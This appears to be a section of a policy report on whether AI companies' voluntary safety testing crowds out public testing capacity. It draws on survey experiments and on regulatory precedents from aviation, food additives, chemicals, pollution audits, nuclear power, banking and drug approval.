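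The participants' other answers suggest that the change was so small because two beliefs offset each other. Those who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and people who thought this tended to support regulation more. The same readers also thought that someone was already fixing the problem, and people who thought this tended to support regulation less. This second belief is the complacency that Leicht predicts among lawmakers.

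Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies, and crowding out might occur only when a whole industry takes part. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a scenario in which every firm takes part. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and this drop was only marginally significant.

This is good reason to doubt that the original effect is large among ordinary voters. It is weaker evidence about activists and officials, because Kim and colleagues sampled only the general public. All of these studies also measure only what happens when people learn about a voluntary programme, and someone who already assumes that companies are dealing with the problem learns nothing new. Kim and colleagues were concerned enough about this to check for it. If company promises have already lowered the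 public's demand for rules, an experiment can find a small effect even though the total effect has been large.

### What people think about AI

Researchers do not appear to have published a survey experiment testing whether telling people about AI companies' safety commitments changes their support for regulation or government testing. The closest study is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms had authority, and whether they were national or international.

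Respondents chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. They also chose government over company authority, but by only about a quarter of that margin. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government, Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. In the workplace, respondents overall did not mind who was in charge. If people care much more about being safe than about who keeps them safe, convincing company testing could satisfy much of their demand for safety. Amengual and Bartley similarly suggest that their own result may arise because people simply want somebody to deal with a distant problem and think companies are well placed to do it.

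American polls that put the choice directly show a much stronger preference for government. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy organisation. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. Mandatory safety testing before release was supported by 71 percent. About two thirds of both Democrats and Republicans wanted to authorise the federal AI testing office, and no other question in these surveys comes closer to the subject of public testing capacity. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, and its interest in the outcome is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

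The two surveys are easier to reconcile than they look, because respondents who weigh three features at once will give each one less weight than respondents asked about a single feature. Researchers can better learn which option people prefer by asking directly, and what people would give up to get it by having them compare whole proposals.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* surveyed more than 1,600 Americans, also in June 2026, and found that they trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether an AI model is safe. Anthropic and the government were then in dispute over a new model. The result suggests that companies may find it hard to reassure the public with tests they mark themselves.

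The evidence on whether trust in companies reduces demand for rules is mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 American survey, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing development or banning advanced systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. Someone who trusts the companies might well accept regulation in general but object to a ban. Both results are correlational, and people who dislike regulation for other reasons may also think better of companies.

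### How far the findings apply to AI testing

Getting a whole industry to join a voluntary programme is much easier in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, than in fishing or food. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, and the White House accord of September 2026 again brought leading companies together. If Malhotra and colleagues are right that broad participation reassures people more than demanding commitments do, a joint promise from all the leading developers could reduce demand for rules even if their tests were poor. But one prominent developer that refused to sign, or signed and then broke its commitments, would weaken the effect more than one of many fishing companies would.

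AI testing can also alarm people by revealing new dangers, which a pledge by Coca-Cola to use less plastic does not do. People learned that the danger was real when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill. Kim and colleagues say that one way voluntary action could change support for regulation is by changing how serious people think the problem is. Company tests that reveal dangers should increase support in this way. The AI Policy Institute's poll took place two months after Anthropic's decision, but without an earlier poll using the same questions, there is no way to tell whether the decision contributed to the large majorities.

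A public failure of company testing could also increase support for regulation, for example if a model passed its developer's tests and then caused serious harm. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where accidents and other prominent events have changed opinion on regulation. They found that people who see AI as riskier more strongly prefer safety over innovation. That preference might lead them to want government testers, or only to want companies to be stricter. The Swiss finding on greenwashing suggests a weaker effect, in which discredited promises stop reducing support for regulation but do not raise it above its original level.

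The largest gap in these experiments as evidence on crowding out is that they measured support for bans, mandates and state intervention, but not views on how many technical staff, such as chemists, a government should employ. A ban on plastic packaging costs the treasury little, while a testing body needs money every year and competes for it with hospitals and schools. Officials set that body's budget, and most voters will never hear what it is. The few experiments that included officials asked them only about tuna and wind turbines.

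Voters' opinions may not be what is holding back public testing. If 65 percent of likely voters want required review and 22 percent prefer voluntary review, a fall of 2 points would still leave a large majority, and Congress has not yet acted on the majority that exists. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether anyone will put in the money and effort to organise a campaign. Answering a pollster takes little effort, so the activists in the original experiments are a better guide than the voters to whether people will campaign. The activists also became less interested in strict rules when a whole industry promised to restrain itself, but nobody has yet repeated that experiment with people who campaign on AI.

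## What happened when other regulators relied on firms' own safety tests?

Older industries offer better evidence than opinion surveys of what happens to a regulator's own engineers after companies have done the safety checks for decades. In American aviation, the government lets manufacturers' employees certify aircraft on its behalf. Food companies can approve many of their own ingredients without telling the government, and chemical companies wrote their own safety code after a disaster. If company testing crowds out public capacity, public expertise in these industries should be weaker because companies took on the work. But a regulator may also hand work to companies because it is already short of staff.

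### Aircraft makers that certify their own aircraft

A new airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for its factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft, all from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing can do work for all three certificates on the FAA's behalf, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019).

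Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a unit within a company do examining and testing that FAA officials would otherwise do. For example, a manufacturer may approve changes to its own designs, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*. Under federal regulations published in the eCFR, a company applies by listing the functions it wants to perform, proposing a unit to perform them and submitting a procedures manual. The FAA may agree if the company qualifies and there is a need to delegate. FAA guidance calls delegation "a privilege, not a right" and says that officials judge the need partly by their own workload and resources. The FAA supervises the unit and can suspend or end the arrangement.

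Manufacturers do more than 90 percent of the certification work on new aircraft and parts, according to a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, cited in AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. That figure alone is not alarming, because a regulator could leave routine checks to companies and keep the most dangerous tenth of the work for itself, as long as its engineers know enough to identify it.

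The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces delegation to the 1958 law that set up the agency and gave its head the power to delegate. In the 1960s, to reduce delays, officials began letting the engineering staff of approved repair stations certify some aircraft modifications. Congress asked for a broader system in 2003, and the FAA created the present one in 2005. This history suggests that the FAA delegated because it had more applications than its staff could handle quickly.

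Delegation may still have kept the agency short of expertise. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2015 audit which found that the FAA lacked a comprehensive process for working out how many certification staff it needed. In 2017, three unions of FAA employees (PASS, NATCA and AFSCME) objected to a planned reorganisation. They said in their *Aircraft Certification “Transformation” Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* that it would cut the share of certification resources spent on direct involvement in approving aircraft from about 40 percent to 15 percent. The unions had jobs to protect, and the 15 percent was a projection. But engineers who spend less time on new designs have fewer chances to learn how they work. Industry, meanwhile, wanted more delegation, and AVweb quotes a Boeing vice president thanking the FAA for having increased it.

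### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA certified the aircraft without recognising the danger. Two of the aircraft later crashed, partly because of the flawed flight-control design. According to Airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*, the crashes killed 346 people and led to a 20-month grounding.

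The Transportation Department's inspector general audited the 737 MAX's certification in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021). The auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that its limitations had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the FAA had inadequate guidance on adding new technology to an existing aircraft and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, and there were gaps in communication. The auditors also criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing's delegated unit.

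These findings are consistent with delegation having left the FAA with too little expertise, but they do not prove it. A larger staff might also have misunderstood MCAS if Boeing had explained it badly. Separating the two causes would require comparing the FAA with a similar regulator that delegated less. The FAA had an earlier warning with Boeing's 787 battery. AVweb reports that investigators blamed insufficient FAA guidance and oversight for a critical safety test missed during the battery's certification.

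A company can also influence tests that the government runs itself. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests when the MAX was being recertified. Those tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, a key question in deciding whether the aircraft was safe to fly.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation in place. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that carries US law, it required an expert panel to review the safety culture of every company with delegated authority to design and build large airliners. The panel also had to judge whether these companies had instilled a commitment to safety in the employees who do the delegated work. A 2018 law had already required the FAA to set up a central office for delegation,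 according to the same site.

Two months after the reform, the inspector general concluded that much work remained (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*). The FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Airfreight.news. This is weak evidence that the reform failed, because two months is too short a time to hire and train engineers. It does show that a disaster and a new law do not immediately give a regulator expertise.

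The FAA has since taken back some delegated work and then returned it. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the agency took over final approval of each 737 MAX in 2019 and each 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors alternated weeks doing the approvals. They reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume the work on all of these aircraft. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said this would free government inspectors to look for defects earlier in manufacturing.

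The weekly turns were a sensible way to check a company's testing, but they were possible only because the FAA had inspectors who could do the same job. They also covered the final checks on finished aircraft, whereas the MCAS failure happened during design approval. Boeing's good results are therefore little evidence of whether the FAA would now understand a new flight-control system.

### Ingredients the government has never heard of

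The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has less information about some food ingredients than the FAA has about aircraft. A 1958 law requires companies to get approval for a new food additive before selling it, but exempts substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). A company may decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies.

According to FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a rule the agency proposed in August 2026, the company must establish with reasonable certainty that the ingredient will do no harm when used as intended. The same standard applies to additives. The data needed to establish safety must be public, and qualified experts must generally agree that the ingredient is safe. But the company judges whether it has met these conditions, and it can then start selling the ingredient without telling the FDA.

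Since 1998, companies have been able to send the FDA a voluntary notice of their conclusion. By March 2025, the agency had filed 1,309 notices for human and animal food. It had no questions about 961 of them and found an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion in 23. In another 231 cases, it stopped evaluating at the company's request. A company may withdraw a notice for an innocent reason, such as a missing study. But because notices are voluntary, a company that expects a bad answer can avoid receiving one and still rely on its own conclusion.

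Nobody knows how many ingredients have reached the market without a notice to the FDA. A 2011 study estimated 1,000 in human food, based partly on interviews with the industry. The FDA now assumes a range of 1,000 to 3,000 across human and animal food. At the midpoint of that range, the agency would have received notices for only about 40 percent of the substances. A further 1,740 flavourings rely on the conclusions of an outside expert panel, which the flavour manufacturers' trade association runs on the industry's terms.

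GAO's *Food Safety* (2010) reported that companies could decide a food substance was safe without the FDA's approval or knowledge. It also noted that a few substances once considered safe had later been banned, and that people had raised concerns about others, including some containing engineered nanomaterials. A follow-up article, *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2021), found that the FDA had addressed only a few of the criticisms.

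The food case comes closest to an official admission that a voluntary system weakened oversight. In its 2026 analysis, the FDA says that its picture of the food supply is incomplete because the notices are voluntary, and that it may learn of an unsafe additive only after a public health concern emerges. Still, Congress created the exemption in 1958, so the FDA never needed to hire people for much of this work, and companies did not take it over from FDA staff.

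The lack of notices may also have made it harder to argue for more staff. An agency can show legislators a long queue of applications when it asks for money, but unreported ingredients don't form a queue. The proposed rule would create one. Ronholm and Hansen (2026) warn in *A Regulatory Mirage*, written for the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, that the extra notices would probably exceed what the FDA can handle without more staff.

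In March 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA to explore a new rule to close the route. National Law Review's *Proposed Rule Expected to Restrict the Use of Food Ingredients* (2025) reports that the draft went to the White House for review that December. The FDA published its proposal in August 2026 and is taking comments until December 9, according to its *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026).

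The FDA's proposal would require companies to send notices for new uses of food ingredients. They could still keep selling an ingredient before sending the notice and while the FDA reviewed it, according to AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?*. *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reports that FDA officials said at an October webinar that the exemption from prior approval would remain. Companies could use a simplified procedure for one year to report ingredients already on the market. If a company failed to send a required notice, the FDA would consider this when deciding which substances to review, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). CSPI (2026), a consumer group, called the proposal an important step but said it lacked clear enforcement and left a major gap for chemicals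 already in use.

Even this modest rule may not survive in court. The FDA used to say it had no authority to require notices, as a lawyer points out in Morrison Foerster's *Proposed Food Additive Reporting Would Upend Decades of Voluntary Disclosure* (2026). Bills before Congress would reform the system, according to Akin Gump's *A New Recipe for GRAS?*. The FDA estimates that its proposal would cost companies and government a combined $10.5 million or so a year, so money alone does not explain the long delay. Doubts about the agency's legal powers probably explain more of it.

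### A safety code for chemical companies

The American chemical industry adopted its code, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how it worked. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the code, which listed more than 100 management practices. It required companies to keep reducing waste and pollution but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association, which had never expelled a member for falling short.

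King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that the Environmental Protection Agency collects from factories. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

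Companies that polluted more than their size and products would suggest were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies or plants, but that test was weak because most members had joined at the start. The study is therefore better evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that it made members worse. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

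The results for accidents were more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that participation in the voluntary code reduced accidents. Companies have a strong reason to prevent explosions, which destroy their own property, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A voluntary code may work better where the company would bear much of the damage itself.

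From 2005, the association required members to get certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

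The auditors' criteria may explain these results. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft of the emissions study, a company had to show that it had a system for setting and pursuing safety and environmental goals. The standard did not specify how much pollution was acceptable, so an auditor could certify a company that followed its procedures and still polluted heavily. The programme still includes outside audits, which nearly 1,200 facilities undergo, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

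The code did help to protect the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. But this was not enough to stop new regulation. Government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002, according to figures cited by Vidovic and colleagues. The association then overhauled the programme, partly because government rules now covered most of its original activities.

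This is evidence against a strong form of crowding out, although the law might have caught up faster without the code. It is also evidence about legal duties, and a government can pass rules without hiring enough people to enforce them. King and Lenox could test the industry's promises because the government had required factories to report their emissions since 1987, before the code began. They wrote that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

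### Did delegation cause the shortage of public experts?

None of these industries offers a clear case of a well-staffed regulator shrinking because companies were testing. The FAA began delegating to reduce delays, Congress exempted many food ingredients from FDA review in 1958, and chemical regulation grew while the voluntary code was in force. The closest evidence of a cut is the FAA's plan to reduce its direct involvement in certification, but the staff may have moved to supervising manufacturers.

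Even when an agency delegates because it is short of staff, delegation can keep its capacity from growing later. Suppose an agency has 100 engineers and enough applications to occupy 150. It lets companies do a third of the work to clear the queue. Ten years later, there are enough applications to occupy 300. The agency can ask the legislature to pay for more engineers or let companies do two thirds of the work, which costs the treasury little. If it delegates more each time, it will still have 100 engineers. Without delegation, the growing queue might have forced the legislature to pay for more.

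Whether this counts as crowding out depends on what the legislature would otherwise have done about the queue. It might have hired engineers, or it might have weakened the rules so that fewer designs needed approval. If it would have weakened the rules, delegation preserved some checking that would have been lost. The FAA's history does not show which was more likely.

The type of failure also seems to affect how quickly a government responds. Congress passed its reform 21 months after the second MAX crash in March 2019, while the FDA took more than 16 years after GAO's audit to propose compulsory notices. Plane crashes are widely reported, and investigators can trace them to a particular design. If a food ingredient slightly raises the risk of an illness that has many other causes, people may never connect the illness to the ingredient, so there is less pressure on the government to act.

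### How much of this applies to frontier AI

Unlike in aviation, companies were testing frontier AI models before governments had specialised bodies for the job. There was no mature public regulator whose engineers could lose their skills, so if company testing has reduced public capacity, it has done so by slowing the growth of new institutions. Most AI companies also don't test under powers delegated by a government. The FAA could take back the job of approving finished aircraft because the law had assigned that job to the agency. According to Funk, it also limited 737 MAX production after a panel flew off one of the planes in January 2024. Few governments have comparable powers over AI models.

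The FAA's difficulty understanding Boeing's technology applies more directly to AI. The agency had decades of experience and the legal power to withhold approval, yet its staff still misunderstood an important piece of Boeing's software. A new testing body that depends on companies for access may understand even less about how a model works. But it can run a model thousands of times and observe what it does, at far lower cost than flying an aircraft. This helps most with dangers the testers have thought to look for.

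In most countries, an AI developer can decide that its own model is safe enough and release it, much as a food company can with a new ingredient. But food companies must meet a legal standard, and the data behind their conclusions must be public. Thousands of obscure ingredients can escape the FDA's attention, whereas officials usually know that a leading AI model exists because its release makes the news, unless the company uses it only internally. They may not have the full test results, so requiring developers to report these would fill a larger gap than requiring them to announce the model.

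Responsible Care is the closest match for AI safety frameworks because its members chose their own targets and judged their own progress, as AI companies do. Its disappointing record with outside certification is a reason for caution about the external audits promised in the White House accord of September 2026. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own procedures may not make the company's models any safer.

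The statistics from the chemical industry are harder to apply to frontier AI. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies, while frontier AI has only a handful and no public record of harm that would let researchers compare companies that promise to test with those that do not. Frontier AI is closer in size to the nuclear power industry, which King and Lenox contrast with the chemical industry. The nuclear industry's self-regulation programme was more successful than Responsible Care, but it also had the backing of a public regulator that could punish companies for ignoring the programme's findings.

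## When has private testing strengthened public oversight?

A regulator backed the nuclear industry's programme but not Responsible Care. Supporters of private testing think such backing determines whether private testing replaces public oversight or adds to it. They think companies should do most of the testing, because companies know their own systems best and can afford it. They want public inspectors to set the standards, check a sample of the results and punish cheating.

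The criminologist John Braithwaite found support for the first part of this argument in interviews with executives. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes an Australian drug factory owned by an American company. Head office sent inspectors twice a year without warning, usually three of them for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors could also set traps. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff would treat a weak result as a mistake and record the drug as full strength, so the manager slipped weak samples into the tests to see who noticed. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this.

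Private inspectors could also examine a larger share of firms than public inspectors did. In 1968, an American association of securities dealers inspected 45 percent of its members. The following year, the Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association.

But a company that is better at finding problems is not necessarily more willing to fix them. Braithwaite expected voluntary programmes to stop violations that cost the company money, and some that did not affect its profits. He expected managers to commonly ignore advice that would reduce profits.

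### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

Braithwaite's solution was enforced self-regulation. The government requires each company to write safety rules for its own circumstances. After hearing from citizens' groups, a regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The company then sets up and pays for an independent inspection unit. If managers overrule the unit, its director must tell the regulator or face criminal prosecution. Government inspectors spend most of their time checking that the unit is independent and tough, though they still inspect companies too small to have one. Breaking an approved rule is against the law.

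In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) made this part of a broader theory that a regulator should begin with persuasion and move to harsher penalties only if a company does not respond. They argue that the harsher the penalties a regulator can credibly threaten, the less often it will have to use them. A company's own rules can also change faster than general ones, because the regulator does not have to find wording that suits a whole industry.

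A regulator needs both checks and penalties to deter cheating. Suppose a company saves $1 million by falsifying a test, and inspectors repeat a random fifth of all tests. If a repeat always exposes a false result, cheating loses money on average once the fine is above $5 million. The government then pays for one test in five and can trust the rest. If inspectors repeat only one test in fifty, the fine has to be above $50 million. If the regulator can't impose a fine, repeating tests deters cheating only if bad publicity hurts the company enough.

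The calculation depends on the inspectors being able to repeat the test and recognise a false result. Approving rules written for a single company takes expertise too. Enforced self-regulation reduces the need for routine inspection, but a government still has to hire experts.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through.

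The result on threats seems to conflict with a theory that relies on penalties. One explanation is that a company that volunteers is more likely to mean its promises than one that will promise almost anything to avoid punishment. Frequent inspections may then keep the volunteer honest. This explanation fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to start with persuasion. However, regulators choose which plants to inspect, so the study can't fully separate the effect of inspections from other differences between plants.

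Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their findings also suggest a risk in letting self-regulation crowd out government inspections. If companies police themselves best when inspectors come often, they may stop policing themselves when inspections are cut.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit yearly audits. Each factory in the experiment chose and paid a private firm to audit it. The state pollution board thought the results too unreliable to use. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), manufacturers complained that the audits were useless because the board never acted on them. In 2010, the Gujarat High Court kept the programme and ordered the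 board to act on the reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system at 473 factories. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, compared with the usual factory-paid fee of about 24,000. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these checks earned more.

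The checks showed that the old system's audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93 percent of factories were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, with most reported readings just below it. When the colleges measured the same pollutant at factories under the old system, 59 percent of readings were over the limit. The usual fee was too low to pay for a proper audit at most factories, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

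The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old one, auditors had understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the reform cut that understatement by nearly 70 percent. Actual pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28 percent. Auditors reported more pollution under the new system even though the factories were polluting less, so anyone who had only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had failed.

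Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

Penalties help explain why the factories responded. The dirtiest ones, which had the most to lose from an honest audit, made nearly all the cuts in pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board seldom took its most severe actions, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, when pollution was only slightly over the limit, but it did so over 70 percent of the time when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

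The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty factories under the old system raised the estimate. When the researchers limit the influence of extreme readings, it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The researchers changed every part of the system at once, so they can't say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy.

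Duflo and colleagues compared two ways of organising private audits, but did not test whether Gujarat would have done better to spend the money on government inspectors. The reform made the board's existing powers more effective, and the board kept it. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the research, the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software assigns the auditors, so officials can't choose them either.

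### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In response, the companies that owned American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and share lessons from mistakes. They had a strong reason to watch one another. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, points out that federal liability law makes plant owners share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, and that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

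GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) describes how INPO worked alongside the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards higher than the legal minimum, but it had no legal authority. The NRC licensed plants, could fine their owners and carried out about 6,000 inspections a year. Its inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations and check that the owner had told the NRC about any serious problem, but they could not base enforcement on the evaluations.

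GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but it did find that the NRC had cut back on some smaller activities because INPO was doing them. In 1982, the NRC reduced the number of special inspections in which teams of experienced staff examined how a plant was managed, citing INPO's similar evaluations. Over about two years, it also decided against issuing about 12 safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry. This was a small share of the roughly 90 notices the NRC issued each year, but the public could not read INPO's notices as it could the NRC's.

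These are unusually clear examples of crowding out because the NRC itself explained why it was doing less. The loss was limited, since the NRC kept its licensing powers and still carried out thousands of other inspections.

Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has since made the same argument on a larger scale, defending a plan for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh knew that process first-hand, having joined INPO on loan from a power company in June 2024, according to Nuclear NewsWire's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

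INPO may be more the justification for these cuts than their cause. The White House had told the NRC to move resources from oversight to licensing, as part of a plan to build many more reactors. Without INPO, the NRC might have received the same instructions, but it would have had a harder time defending them.

INPO's record also comes from established power companies, and newer ones may not join. INPO can't make them join, whereas the NRC can require them to obey its rules. When Camacho was writing, only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though others said they might join later.

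No American nuclear plant has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, and Camacho cites modelling from 1998 as evidence that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reduced unexpected shutdowns. Public regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

### Banks that measure their own risks

Bank supervisors routinely depend on banks' own testing. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, known as capital, to absorb losses, and riskier loans require more capital. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, banks may estimate this risk with their own models if their supervisor approves.

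When a bank's own risk model determines how much capital it needs, the bank has a reason to make loans look safe. Suppose a bank needs capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-adjusted lending. If its model counts a €100 loan as €50, the bank needs €4 of capital. If the model counts the loan as €25, it needs only €2. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks' models underestimated how often borrowers would default. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

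The European Central Bank (ECB) became the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and then spent several years checking their models in a project called the Targeted Review of Internal Models. Its inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The ECB reported in April 2021 that the review had increased the banks' risk-adjusted lending by about €275 billion, or 12 percent, so the banks needed more capital. It let them continue using their models but restricted some.

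As a public supervisor, the ECB could compare how different banks modelled similar loans, which no single bank could do, and its inspectors could use unusually low estimates to decide where to look. It could also withdraw a bank's permission to use a model, and the bank would then have to use a standard formula that usually requires more capital.

Letting banks use their own models probably increased public expertise, because a supervisor who has to approve models needs staff who understand them. But supervisors needed much of that expertise only because banks could use their own models. A simple formula for everyone would have required fewer specialists, though it would have measured risk less precisely. Regulators have since agreed to limit how much banks can gain from their models. Under a rule the European Union is phasing in, a bank's total risk-adjusted lending can't fall below 72.5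 percent of what the standard formula gives.

### Drug companies that pay for their reviewers

American drug companies run and pay for trials of their own medicines. Reviewers at the FDA examine the results, often reanalysing the data themselves, and a company can't sell a new medicine without the agency's approval. By the early 1990s, the FDA had too few reviewers, and companies and patients were complaining about delays. In 1992, Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and hire reviewers with the money. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines.

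Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the staff reviewing drugs had grown by 77 percent in the first eight years. Here, private money paid for a larger public body. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Carpenter and colleagues (2003) found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* that additional staff made reviews faster whether fees or taxes paid for them.

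Congress also tried to stop the fees from crowding out public money. The FDA may collect them only if its spending on drug review from ordinary government funds keeps pace with inflation. This protected drug review, but the auditors found that the FDA had met the condition partly by cutting staff and funding for its other work. A rule that protects funding for one part of an agency can therefore crowd out funding for other parts.

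The fees also influenced what kind of capacity the FDA built. At first, the FDA couldn't spend them on monitoring medicines already on sale. Congress relaxed this limit in 2002 and removed it in 2007. For the first decade, the money therefore helped the FDA approve medicines, which companies wanted, but didn't directly help it discover mistaken approvals later.

Critics worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Fees pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years. The evidence that this arrangement has made approvals less safe is mixed. The 2002 audit found that 3.1 percent of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after. Withdrawals are rare,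 so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines are more to blame than the industry fees themselves, but the FDA accepted the deadlines in exchange for those fees.

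Companies that pay FDA fees cannot choose their own reviewers or withhold payment over a bad verdict. In this respect, the fees are more like Gujarat's central pool for paying auditors than its old audit market, in which companies chose and paid their own.

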